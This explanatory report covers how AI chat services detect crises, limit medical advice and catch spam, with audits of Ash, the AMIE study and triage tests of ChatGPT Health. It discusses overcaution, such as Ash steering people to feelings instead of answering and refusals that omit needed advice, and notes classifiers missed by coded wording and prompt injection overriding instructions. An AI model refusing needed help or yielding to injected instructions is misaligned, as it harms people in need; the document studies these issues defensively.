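SonderMind is also more worried about false alarms. Reed compares a wrong intervention to slamming a door in someone's face, because a person who has finally asked for support may feel rejected and more alone. The company wants more correct interventions, not just more interventions, though Reed says it still leans slightly towards caution.

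Sonder therefore responds to a user's message in one of three ways. If someone writes that they are hiding from a drunk husband who they think is about to hurt them, Sonder shows local resources and ends the conversation. If someone is unsure whether a past experience was assault, it shows resources but keeps talking if the user wants to. A message about ordinary relationship trouble goes straight to the main model, and the user never notices the check. Topic alone can't separate these messages, since all three could be about the same marriage, so the check has to detect whether the danger is happening now.

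The hardest messages to catch don't mention danger. One of SonderMind's clinicians gave the example of someone who packs a single box "to feel what it would be like to be gone". A list of banned words would miss this, and a general moderation filter might too. Adding the sentence to the list wouldn't catch other unusual phrasings, and a check that flagged every mention of a box would interrupt people who were moving house.

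SonderMind's engineers turn such cases into tests. A clinician reads the recorded conversation, marks the message at which the check should have fired and notes what it should have detected. A program converts the notes into a test that replays the conversation up to that message. Every later change to a prompt, model or guardrail goes through the same test, and the results help determine whether the change can be released. The exact message matters because a check that detects the danger five messages later may be too late.

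In Reed and colleagues' demonstration, the check went from handling two of six indirect self-harm cases correctly to handling all six. For coded references to suicide, it went from three of five to all five. These perfect scores are weak evidence of how the check would handle new messages, because there were only 11 cases and the engineers may have adjusted the system using those same cases.

In June 2026, SonderMind published 200 synthetic test scenarios for input checks and 100 for output checks. Real interactions inspired some of them, and licensed clinicians reviewed them all. The input scenarios include crises, domestic abuse and accounts of past trauma, while the output scenarios include diagnoses and medication advice (SonderMind, 2026). In a separate post for developers, SonderMind (2026) explains that the scenarios concentrate on ambiguous cases near the boundary between two responses.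 They are therefore useful for comparing two versions of a check, but not for estimating a check's error rates in live use, where most messages are much easier. SonderMind hasn't published those rates.

Developers who build such checks may also have to deal with the model provider's own filters. SonderMind turned off the built-in guardrails at the start because they blocked almost everything in the team's test conversations. Reed didn't name the provider. The decision makes sense for a service where people are expected to talk about self-harm, but it makes SonderMind more dependent on its own checks.

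### Ash: a fast stage, then a slower one

Ash relies mainly on its chatbot to handle crises. Slingshot trained the model on psychotherapy data it had stripped of identifying details, then on experts' annotations, partly so that it would recognise suicide risk and refer people to 988 or a local equivalent. A separate classifier monitors the user's messages in parallel, without access to the model's replies.

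The classifier is a cascade. Its first stage converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned this stage for high recall and relies on a slower language model, the verifier, to remove false alarms. Grow and SonderMind use language models to examine every message and describe no similar first stage.

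When the verifier confirms a risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The conversation continues, but the app monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. A user who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago may see the banner while Ash keeps discussing it with them. A false alarm does less harm this way because the user can ignore the banner and keep talking.

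One user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as self-harm scars, and colours showed the level of risk, with black for intense thoughts and red for being about to act. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier didn't flag the messages because they never explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. The main model decoded them and offered crisis resources.

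### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence about missed cases than Grow or SonderMind has published. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge examined each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (self-harm without intent to die).

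If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the team required flags in at least three runs.

| | September | December | Total |
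|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags from the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Conversations sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Real cases that the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Real cases with no crisis resources from Ash either | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 real cases, so it caught at most 85% (456 of 536) of the real cases among the judge's flags. That figure assumes all 456 of its detections in the table were correct, and any false alarms among them would lower it. This is a little disappointing for a system whose first stage is tuned for high recall.

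The main model made up for most of it by offering crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases. That is good evidence for training the model as well as adding a separate check. It also means a company couldn't expect the same protection if it attached Ash's classifier to a chatbot that offers crisis resources less reliably.

The three remaining cases concerned self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but did not provide a hotline. In the third, the user felt like cutting, talked to Ash and later reported that the urge had gone. Ash had given this user crisis resources a week earlier and did so again three days later. Counting the third conversation as a failure is strict, and a therapist might have handled it much the same way.

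Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those, so there was nothing to miss in them. Among conversations with real risk, the failure rate is between 0.56% (three of 536, if every detection by the classifier was correct) and 3.75% (three of 80, if none was). It is probably much nearer the low end, but likely higher than the published rate.

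Because the judge could also have missed cases, clinicians reviewed a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing the judge's or classifier's results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all conversations.

That limit is less reassuring than it sounds because only 1% of the conversations in the sample contained a risk. A failure in 0.5% of all conversations would therefore mean failing about half the people who needed help. With only six real cases, the data can't exclude a miss rate as high as 46% among people at risk. Nothing suggests that the rate is close to that, but ruling it out would take a much larger random sample.

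The judge's false alarms are easier to count. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 344 conversations they reviewed (77%). The stricter threshold in December reduced this share from 84% to 49%. In the random sample, the judge flagged 11 conversations at the December threshold, and six involved real risk. That precision is acceptable here because a false alarm only takes up a psychologist's time.

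These figures don't show how often Ash's users get an unnecessary banner. The psychologists reviewed conversations that the classifier had missed, not the 456 it had detected, so the audit hardly tests for false alarms. Reviewing even 100 of those detections would have given a useful estimate.

Ash may be overcautious in another way. The same paper compares it with six general-purpose models on 30 questions about suicide, without the classifier or any other product safeguards. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash gave a direct answer in 25 of 100 runs, while the other models did so in 74 to 100. Instead, it often turns the conversation to how the person is feeling, which might be good practice with a worried user but irritating for a teacher preparing a lesson. In a test covering self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's replies contained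 harmful content, compared with 17% to 52% for the other models.

Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The audit covered only conversations of at least three messages, from users who had agreed to share data for research. Outsiders can't repeat it because the transcripts are private, for good reason. Still, the paper is far more informative than a single figure of 99%, because it describes each failure and gives enough numbers for readers to calculate less flattering rates.

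### ChatGPT: changing the model

General-purpose chatbots also receive messages from people in crisis. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that reroutes sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

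The router has to choose a model before that model can start writing, so it works more like a blocking check than a parallel one. Its mistakes are fairly mild, because someone who gets the more careful model by accident still receives an answer. They might notice a change in tone or speed, and users who deliberately chose a model may resent the switch, but they don't lose access to the service.

At first, the router sent these messages to reasoning models. By October, OpenAI (2025) had switched it to sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant for people using GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, partly to give them a helpful response sooner. A long silence after a message about suicide could feel like indifference, so a faster model might be the better choice even if it is somewhat less capable.

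OpenAI has released newer models since then, and it is unclear which of them now receives sensitive messages or whether the router still follows the same rules. From the start, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how sensitive or emotional a topic had to be to cause a switch, as heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out. Without that threshold or any published error rates, it is hard to judge how many people in crisis stay with the ordinary model.

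### What California and New York require

Two American states require some form of crisis detection in companion chatbots (roughly, chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user over time). California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires both reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a referral to crisis services.

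Ash, coach and Sonder could all satisfy the referral requirement, but each law's definition determines whether a particular app counts as a companion. Neither law sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, or specifies whether a check should hold the reply.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The number will be hard to interpret without an audit like Ash's, because a chatbot that issues few referrals may have few users in crisis or may be failing to detect most of them.

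## Medical advice: AMIE, Hinge Health and ChatGPT Health

Crisis checks look for people in danger, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health want to know what a blood test means or whether two medicines are safe to take together. A health assistant has to decide how much to tell them, since either a wrong answer or a refusal can hurt someone.

Google, Hinge Health and OpenAI set different limits on their medical AI. A version of Google's research system AMIE questions patients but leaves every diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. Hinge Health, which treats joint and muscle pain online, uses ordinary code for emergencies and its model for most other messages. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health answers health questions directly.

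### One question, three rules

Suppose a woman asks a health assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" A pharmacist would probably ask which tablets she takes and whether she has kidney problems. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, make many blood pressure medicines less effective, and cause stomach bleeding. It can also damage the kidneys when taken with some common combinations of these medicines.

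The table shows what she would get under three possible rules, and how the result changes if she adds more detail.

| Her message | Ban on medical topics | Information but no advice | Emergency-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Refusal | A general explanation of the risks | A direct answer, ideally after asking which tablets she takes |
| She adds that she takes ramipril and a water tablet | Refusal | The same general explanation | Advice to avoid ibuprofen and ask about an alternative |
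| She adds that she has taken ibuprofen all week and her stools have turned black | Refusal | The same general explanation, unless the rule has an exception for emergencies | Instructions to get urgent care |

The ban is the easiest rule to enforce, because a small classifier can recognise a medical question from a single message. It is also the least helpful, because the woman still has a headache and may well take the ibuprofen without learning about the risk.

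The second rule is much harder to check. "People who take ramipril and a water tablet should usually avoid ibuprofen" is general information, but it becomes advice once she mentions that she takes both. An output check therefore has to read the conversation as well as the reply. GOV.UK Chat applies a similar rule when it refuses requests for advice.

The emergency-only rule gives her the most useful answers but relies on the main model to get them right. It also relies on her to mention the black stools. She may leave them out if she doesn't know they can be a sign of bleeding, and an input check can't flag a symptom that isn't in the message.

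### AMIE: a history without a diagnosis

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a version of AMIE that follows the second rule. During the conversation, the system may not give individualised medical advice, which they define as either a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation tailored to that patient, such as a medicine, a test, a referral or a lifestyle change.

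AMIE first asks the patient about symptoms, medical history and medicines. It then drafts a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks more questions to choose between them. It then summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and explains that a doctor will review the conversation. A separate component writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The doctor can edit both, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

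The model that talks to the patient has instructions not to give advice, but worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A second model, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before the patient sees it. Its prompt contains the definition of advice and many examples, and the developers tuned it on earlier AMIE conversations that medical students had labelled. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the delay.

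This is a blocking output check, but it repairs the reply instead of refusing, so the conversation can continue. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system acknowledged the worry and said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. The wait for the check also matters less than in most chatbots, because the patient will be waiting for a doctor anyway.

Emergencies are harder to fit into this design. On a literal reading of the definition, "Call an ambulance now" is a recommendation tailored to the patient, so the guardrail might remove it. A public service would need an explicit exception for emergencies, because a doctor who reads the note an hour later could be too late. Doctors who tried the system also wanted more flexible ways to escalate a patient's care and to contact the patient directly.

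Vedadi and colleagues mention Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan that has faster human review. Mo excludes high-risk conversations, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. That is quick enough to correct bad advice about a rash, but doctors must be on duty whenever patients use the service.

### What the AMIE study found

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system in 60 invented medical scenarios. Actors playing the patients went through each scenario three times by text, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and another group of doctors rated the results.

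| | AMIE with guardrails | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, by automatic rating | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

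The guardrail worked well, but the first two rows show how hard it can be to distinguish advice from a request for information. Raters found possible advice in six of AMIE's 60 consultations and definite advice in none. In one of the six, the system told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a routine request for information or a recommendation to monitor a condition.

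A single rater judged each consultation. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time. No guardrail can be much more accurate than the labels that define its task, so deciding how to label the common disputed cases would help a company more than further tuning the prompt. Because there were only 60 consultations, the true rate of definite violations could be as high as about 5%.

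The study is better evidence that AMIE can follow an unusual instruction, to withhold advice, than that it is a better clinician. Doctors normally give advice during a consultation, and the doctors in the study had no training in withholding it.

A doctor's review is supposed to be AMIE's final safeguard. It took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. According to the raters, the doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Some of the apparent harm may reflect disagreements between the doctors and the raters, and the doctors did consistently correct details AMIE had made up.

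AMIE also asked about only 64% of the danger signs listed for each scenario, though the two groups of clinicians asked about fewer (40% and 52%). Even a good doctor wouldn't be expected to ask about every one. The guardrail doesn't affect this score because it checks for forbidden advice, not missing questions.

### Hinge Health: code before the model

Rashi Agrawal, who leads AI at Hinge Health, described the company's design in a conference talk. Ordinary code runs before the model on every turn. If a user mentions self-harm or an acute medical emergency, the code directs them to 911 or 988 without passing the message to the conversational model. The code also checks the user's identity and keeps clinical questions away from the technical support agent.

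*Guardrails First* (Agrawal, 2026) states, "What can never be wrong cannot be left to probability." A model may respond differently to the same message on different days, and a prompt injection may override its instructions. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, runs in a few milliseconds and is easy to test. Once the rule triggers an escalation, the model can't talk the user out of it.

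But code can guarantee only what happens after the system recognises an emergency. AI Engineer's *Guardrails First* (2026), a write-up of the talk, points out that Agrawal doesn't explain how the system recognises one. Code that looks for the words "chest pain" would escalate "My father had chest pain in 2015" and miss "It feels like someone is sitting on my chest".

If a model does the recognising, recognition is again probabilistic, although the steps that follow stay fixed. This is still better than leaving everything to the main model, because the recogniser has only one job and developers can measure its recall separately. Agrawal gives no recall or false-positive rate for Hinge Health.

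*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the rule-based symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent advice line. The checker missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both models caught it. The checker classified every non-emergency correctly, while both models treated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. The study included far too few emergencies to show which approach is better.

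The NHS checker has an advantage over a filter on free text because it asks fixed questions and applies its rules to the answers. A health assistant could do the same. When the woman asks about ibuprofen, code could first ask her about kidney disease, water tablets and black stools, and the model could answer after she replies. The questions would take her perhaps ten seconds, and the service would no longer depend on her knowing which details matter.

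Hinge Health also uses LLM judges to score live conversations, but the judges can be wrong too. In Agrawal's example, a user asks about caffeine and the assistant gives the usual limit of 400 mg a day for most adults, or less for people who are pregnant or take certain medicines. The judge flags this as a hallucination because the assistant never checked whether the user was pregnant. A judge could easily make the same mistake with the ibuprofen question, where "avoid it if you have kidney disease" is a sensible warning, not a claim about the woman. Agrawal advises checking whether the judge is right before changing the assistant.

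### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, at first for a limited number of users. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it two days later. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as test results (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

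They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. This gave 960 prompts, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had set the correct level in advance, and in half the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels.

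In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65% of the cases where the patient could safely stay at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 52% figure comes from just two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In a separate test of four more familiar emergencies, ChatGPT Health caught all of them.

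| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. Test results showed slightly raised carbon dioxide, which ChatGPT Health correctly described as an early sign of poor ventilation. But it then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Digital Health Insights (2026) highlights this mismatch between the explanation and the advice. An output check could hold any reply that describes a sign of respiratory failure and then recommends waiting.

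Test results helped ChatGPT Health with mild illnesses. For a sore throat, it chose the right level of care every time when a strep test was negative, but recommended care that was too urgent in 13 of 16 responses without the test. For diabetic ketoacidosis, test results made it less cautious, because some of its explanations treated normal values as reassuring. A guardrail that applied looser checks whenever the model had test results would therefore have failed in some of the most dangerous cases.

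In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family also raised the share of responses that moved to a different level, from 3% to 13%. Most of those responses stayed within the range the doctors accepted, so the effect was probably not dangerous in most cases.

### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each scenario and 16 variants of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, or 18%, according to counts in the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper.

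| Scenario | Banner with test results | Banner with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of taking pills | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the first row, the banner appeared less often when a page of normal blood results was included, but in the second row it appeared more often. The explanation must therefore be more complicated than the results suppressing the banner.

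The banner appeared less often for patients with active suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind (17% of responses) than for those who did not (24%). Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted, but the evidence is thin because a single scenario in each group accounts for all of that group's banners. The results are better described as unpredictable, which is still a serious problem.

The banner failures and the asthma failures need different fixes. In the asthma case, the main model gave bad advice and nothing stopped it. OpenAI could address this by retraining the model or adding a medical output check, but not by making the crisis banner more sensitive. In the pills case, the model told every patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers' doctors accepted, but half the patients got no crisis line because the guardrail didn't trigger. A better medical model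 might not fix that problem.

### OpenAI's reply and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompts did require ChatGPT Health to answer a single message with one letter, even if it would usually have asked a question first. OpenAI also told Medical Economics that it was still working on the model's safety before a wider release.

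A retest partly supports the objection. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original cases. It didn't include ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in the researchers' region. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the format.

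| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter with an explanation, as in the first study | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |

The free-text answers were often better than their scores suggested. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two LLM judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of the low-scoring emergency answers considered them appropriate and safe.

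The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use. But the retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe either. With the original prompts, the six models still missed the version of the asthma case without test results in eight of 12 attempts, although the reviewing doctor doubted that it was a clear emergency. A conditional plan also works only if the patient can test for ketones and does so. The retest provides no evidence about the banner because it used the models outside the ChatGPT app.

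Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4.7% of responses, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The questions differ from Mount Sinai's, so comparing the results can't show how much models have improved. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is also only four of 50 responses.

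*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that a model's own confidence rating would be nearly useless as a guardrail for deciding when to send a conversation to a person. The chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence in every one of those answers. They reported high confidence in about 96% of all their answers, so the rating carried very little information.

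OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that automatic monitors flagged factual problems in 71% fewer health responses than two months earlier. Doctors who compared responses also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer danger signs than both older models and other doctors who wrote their own answers. But a 71% fall could be from 10% to 3% or from 0.1% to 0.03%, and with billions of health messages a week, either would leave many flawed answers.

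### What an answer leaves out

Most guardrails check for something bad in a message or reply, but in medicine the more common danger may be that something important is missing. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a medicine, by how much good or harm each would do. A model could lose points for recommending a harmful action or for omitting a necessary one.

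The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors. The benchmark may somewhat overstate the share of omissions, because its automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. The questions also came from doctors who wanted a full plan for a difficult patient, so the rates don't apply to someone asking about a headache.

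Omissions are very hard for an ordinary output check to catch. Suppose the assistant tells the woman, "Yes, ibuprofen is usually fine for a few days. Take it with food." A filter that reads the reply sentence by sentence would pass both sentences, because neither encourages harm. The reply is dangerous because it never mentions her kidneys, her other tablets or the signs of bleeding.

Catching omissions requires knowing what a good answer would contain. For common questions, a company could write checklists, such as three warnings that must appear in any answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure medicine. For everything else, it could use a second model to look for omissions, but that model would need about as much medical knowledge as the first. Wu and colleagues found that reviews between models helped only when a strong model did the final review. Teams that mixed models from different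 companies did better than models that reviewed their own work.

A check for omissions also has to wait for the end of the reply, since a warning might still be coming. If the reply is streamed, an omission is easier to repair than bad advice, because the service can leave the text on the screen and add the missing warning underneath. This would still be risky if the reply began with "Yes" and the woman stopped reading there, so for questions about medicines it would be safer to hold the reply until the check is done.

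### The cost of refusing

A chatbot that refuses to answer a medical question leaves out any advice the person needed, so a refusal isn't automatically safe. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, and this had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. A refusal isn't quite the same as doing nothing, though, because a person whom a chatbot turns away may still ask a pharmacist.

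*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for omissions, while Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. Opus itself assigned the main scores, which is a reason to distrust its lead. All six models scored worse on omissions than on harmful advice, so a company that measures only harmful advice could make its assistant more cautious and wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

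In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. By late July, more than 300 million people a week were asking health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Medical Economics reports that about seven in ten of these conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, when a user told to "ask your doctor" may have to wait until morning.

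Suppose each of those 300 million people asks one question a week and one question in 1,000 is about a real emergency. An assistant that missed 5% of the emergencies would miss 15,000 a week. A check that wrongly refused 1% of the other questions would turn away about three million people. Most of them would lose very little, while some of the 15,000 could die, so accepting many false alarms to catch more emergencies would be reasonable.

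But a service can still answer the question when it raises a false alarm. It could put emergency advice above its answer, much like the crisis banners in other apps. The woman asking about ibuprofen would then see an unnecessary line about calling an ambulance, but she would still get the answer about her kidneys.

### Lawsuits and American rules

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly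 killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

The next day, OpenAI opened the health feature to adults across the United States. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). This could help with the ibuprofen question, because the assistant might already have a record of which tablets the woman takes. An answer based on her records would also be harder to describe as general information.

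In another case, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Both suits test whether laws written for unlicensed human practitioners also apply to a company's software. If courts decide that they do, AMIE's ban on individual advice would look legally necessary. Otherwise, companies could still be liable for carelessness, and the quality of their emergency checks would matter more than whether an answer counts as advice.

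Federal law can treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals, but not software for patients. Gizmodo reports that early in 2026, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commissioner Marty Makary told Fox Business that some devices and software can provide health information without FDA regulation. It is debatable whether that applies to a chatbot that reads someone's medical records and recommends when to see a doctor.

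Three other laws affect the line less directly, and none of them requires a chatbot's advice to be correct. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A Texas law that took effect the same month requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

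Utah, by contrast, allows AI tools to renew some prescriptions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. A regulator that required this would have to choose the test format carefully, because the same six models missed 17% of the emergencies in one format and 50% in another.

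## Spam: detection across messages and accounts

Spam checks often need to compare conversations from different users, because a florist's request for a marketing email looks the same as one of the thousands of near-identical requests that a spam network sends. Crisis and medical checks may need a whole conversation, but they rarely need other users' conversations.

### Three problems called spam

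People use the word for three problems in AI services, and each needs different checks.

One kind of spam is junk sent to an assistant, such as newsletters, sales pitches and random text. It wastes computing and staff time. In June 2024, a business testing Fin, a customer service assistant made by the software company Intercom, complained on a forum that Fin treated marketing emails as requests for help (*How to avoid Fin trying to offer solutions to marketing emails*, 2024). Nobody answered Fin's replies, so the business expected Intercom to count each case as "assumed resolved" and charge for it.

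Users can also have the assistant write spam. This harms people outside the service, who receive the messages or read the fake comments. An output check may miss it, because effective spam is polite and well written.

Fake or automated accounts may never produce a spam message. Their owners may instead want free use, or access they can resell. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* includes spamming crisis helplines, faking likes and comments, and managing multiple accounts to evade detection under "scaled abuse".

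General-purpose classifiers such as Llama Guard have no class for spam, so companies have to build their own checks. It makes sense to start with the least expensive ones.

### From a counter to a language model

A rate limit on each account's messages needs only a counter, so it can run before every reply with almost no delay. It stops a script on one account from sending thousands of messages but does little against a network of accounts. With a limit of 60 messages an hour, 40 accounts can send 2,400 an hour without any of them exceeding it.

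Large operations spread their traffic like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to train its own models on Claude's replies, which is known as distillation. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, or 36 an hour, which a programmer with a busy coding assistant could easily reach.

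The next cheapest check looks for repeated text. A program can detect exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of the messages, but changing a single letter changes the fingerprint. To find near-copies, it can split each message into overlapping runs of three words and calculate:

similarity = runs found in both messages / runs found in either message

A 100-word email has 98 three-word runs. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the two versions share 95 runs out of 101, a similarity of 94%. But a spammer can ask a language model to reword the email for every recipient, which could bring the similarity close to zero without changing the offer. Honest people may also send matching text, such as patients who copy the same sentence from a clinic's letter into their questions.

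A small model can detect gibberish from a single message. In Red Hat's demonstration assistant for patient services, the gibberish detector runs separately from the main model. The recommended set-up has eight processor cores for all the detectors, while the main model also needs a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory. Filtering out gibberish before it reaches the main model therefore reduces the load on the more expensive hardware. In a health service, though, a detector might mistake a misspelt medicine for gibberish, and a stroke can garble a person's typing. It would be safer to ask the user to rephrase and show emergency advice than to drop the message.

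Account and payment details can suggest who is behind the messages. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. A service can check some of this at sign-up, but links between accounts take longer to appear. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to DeepSeek had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

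Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation, since families share cards and universities share internet addresses. An account's history may not help either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation and then abandoned it.

The single-message check that takes the most compute is usually a language model given a written definition of spam. In Discourse's guide for forum administrators, *Setting up spam detection in your community*, the administrator writes that definition in a prompt. A model can detect a sales pitch even when the wording is new, but it can't determine from one message how many similar messages exist.

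| Signal | What it examines | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The number of recent messages from an account | Before the reply |
| Repetition | The message and earlier ones | Before the reply for known texts, afterwards for new ones |
| Gibberish detection | The message | Before the reply |
| Account and payment signals | Sign-up details and links between accounts | At sign-up for some details, afterwards for most links |
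| Model-based classification | The message or conversation | Before the reply or beside it |
| Grouping of conversations | Traffic from many accounts | Afterwards |

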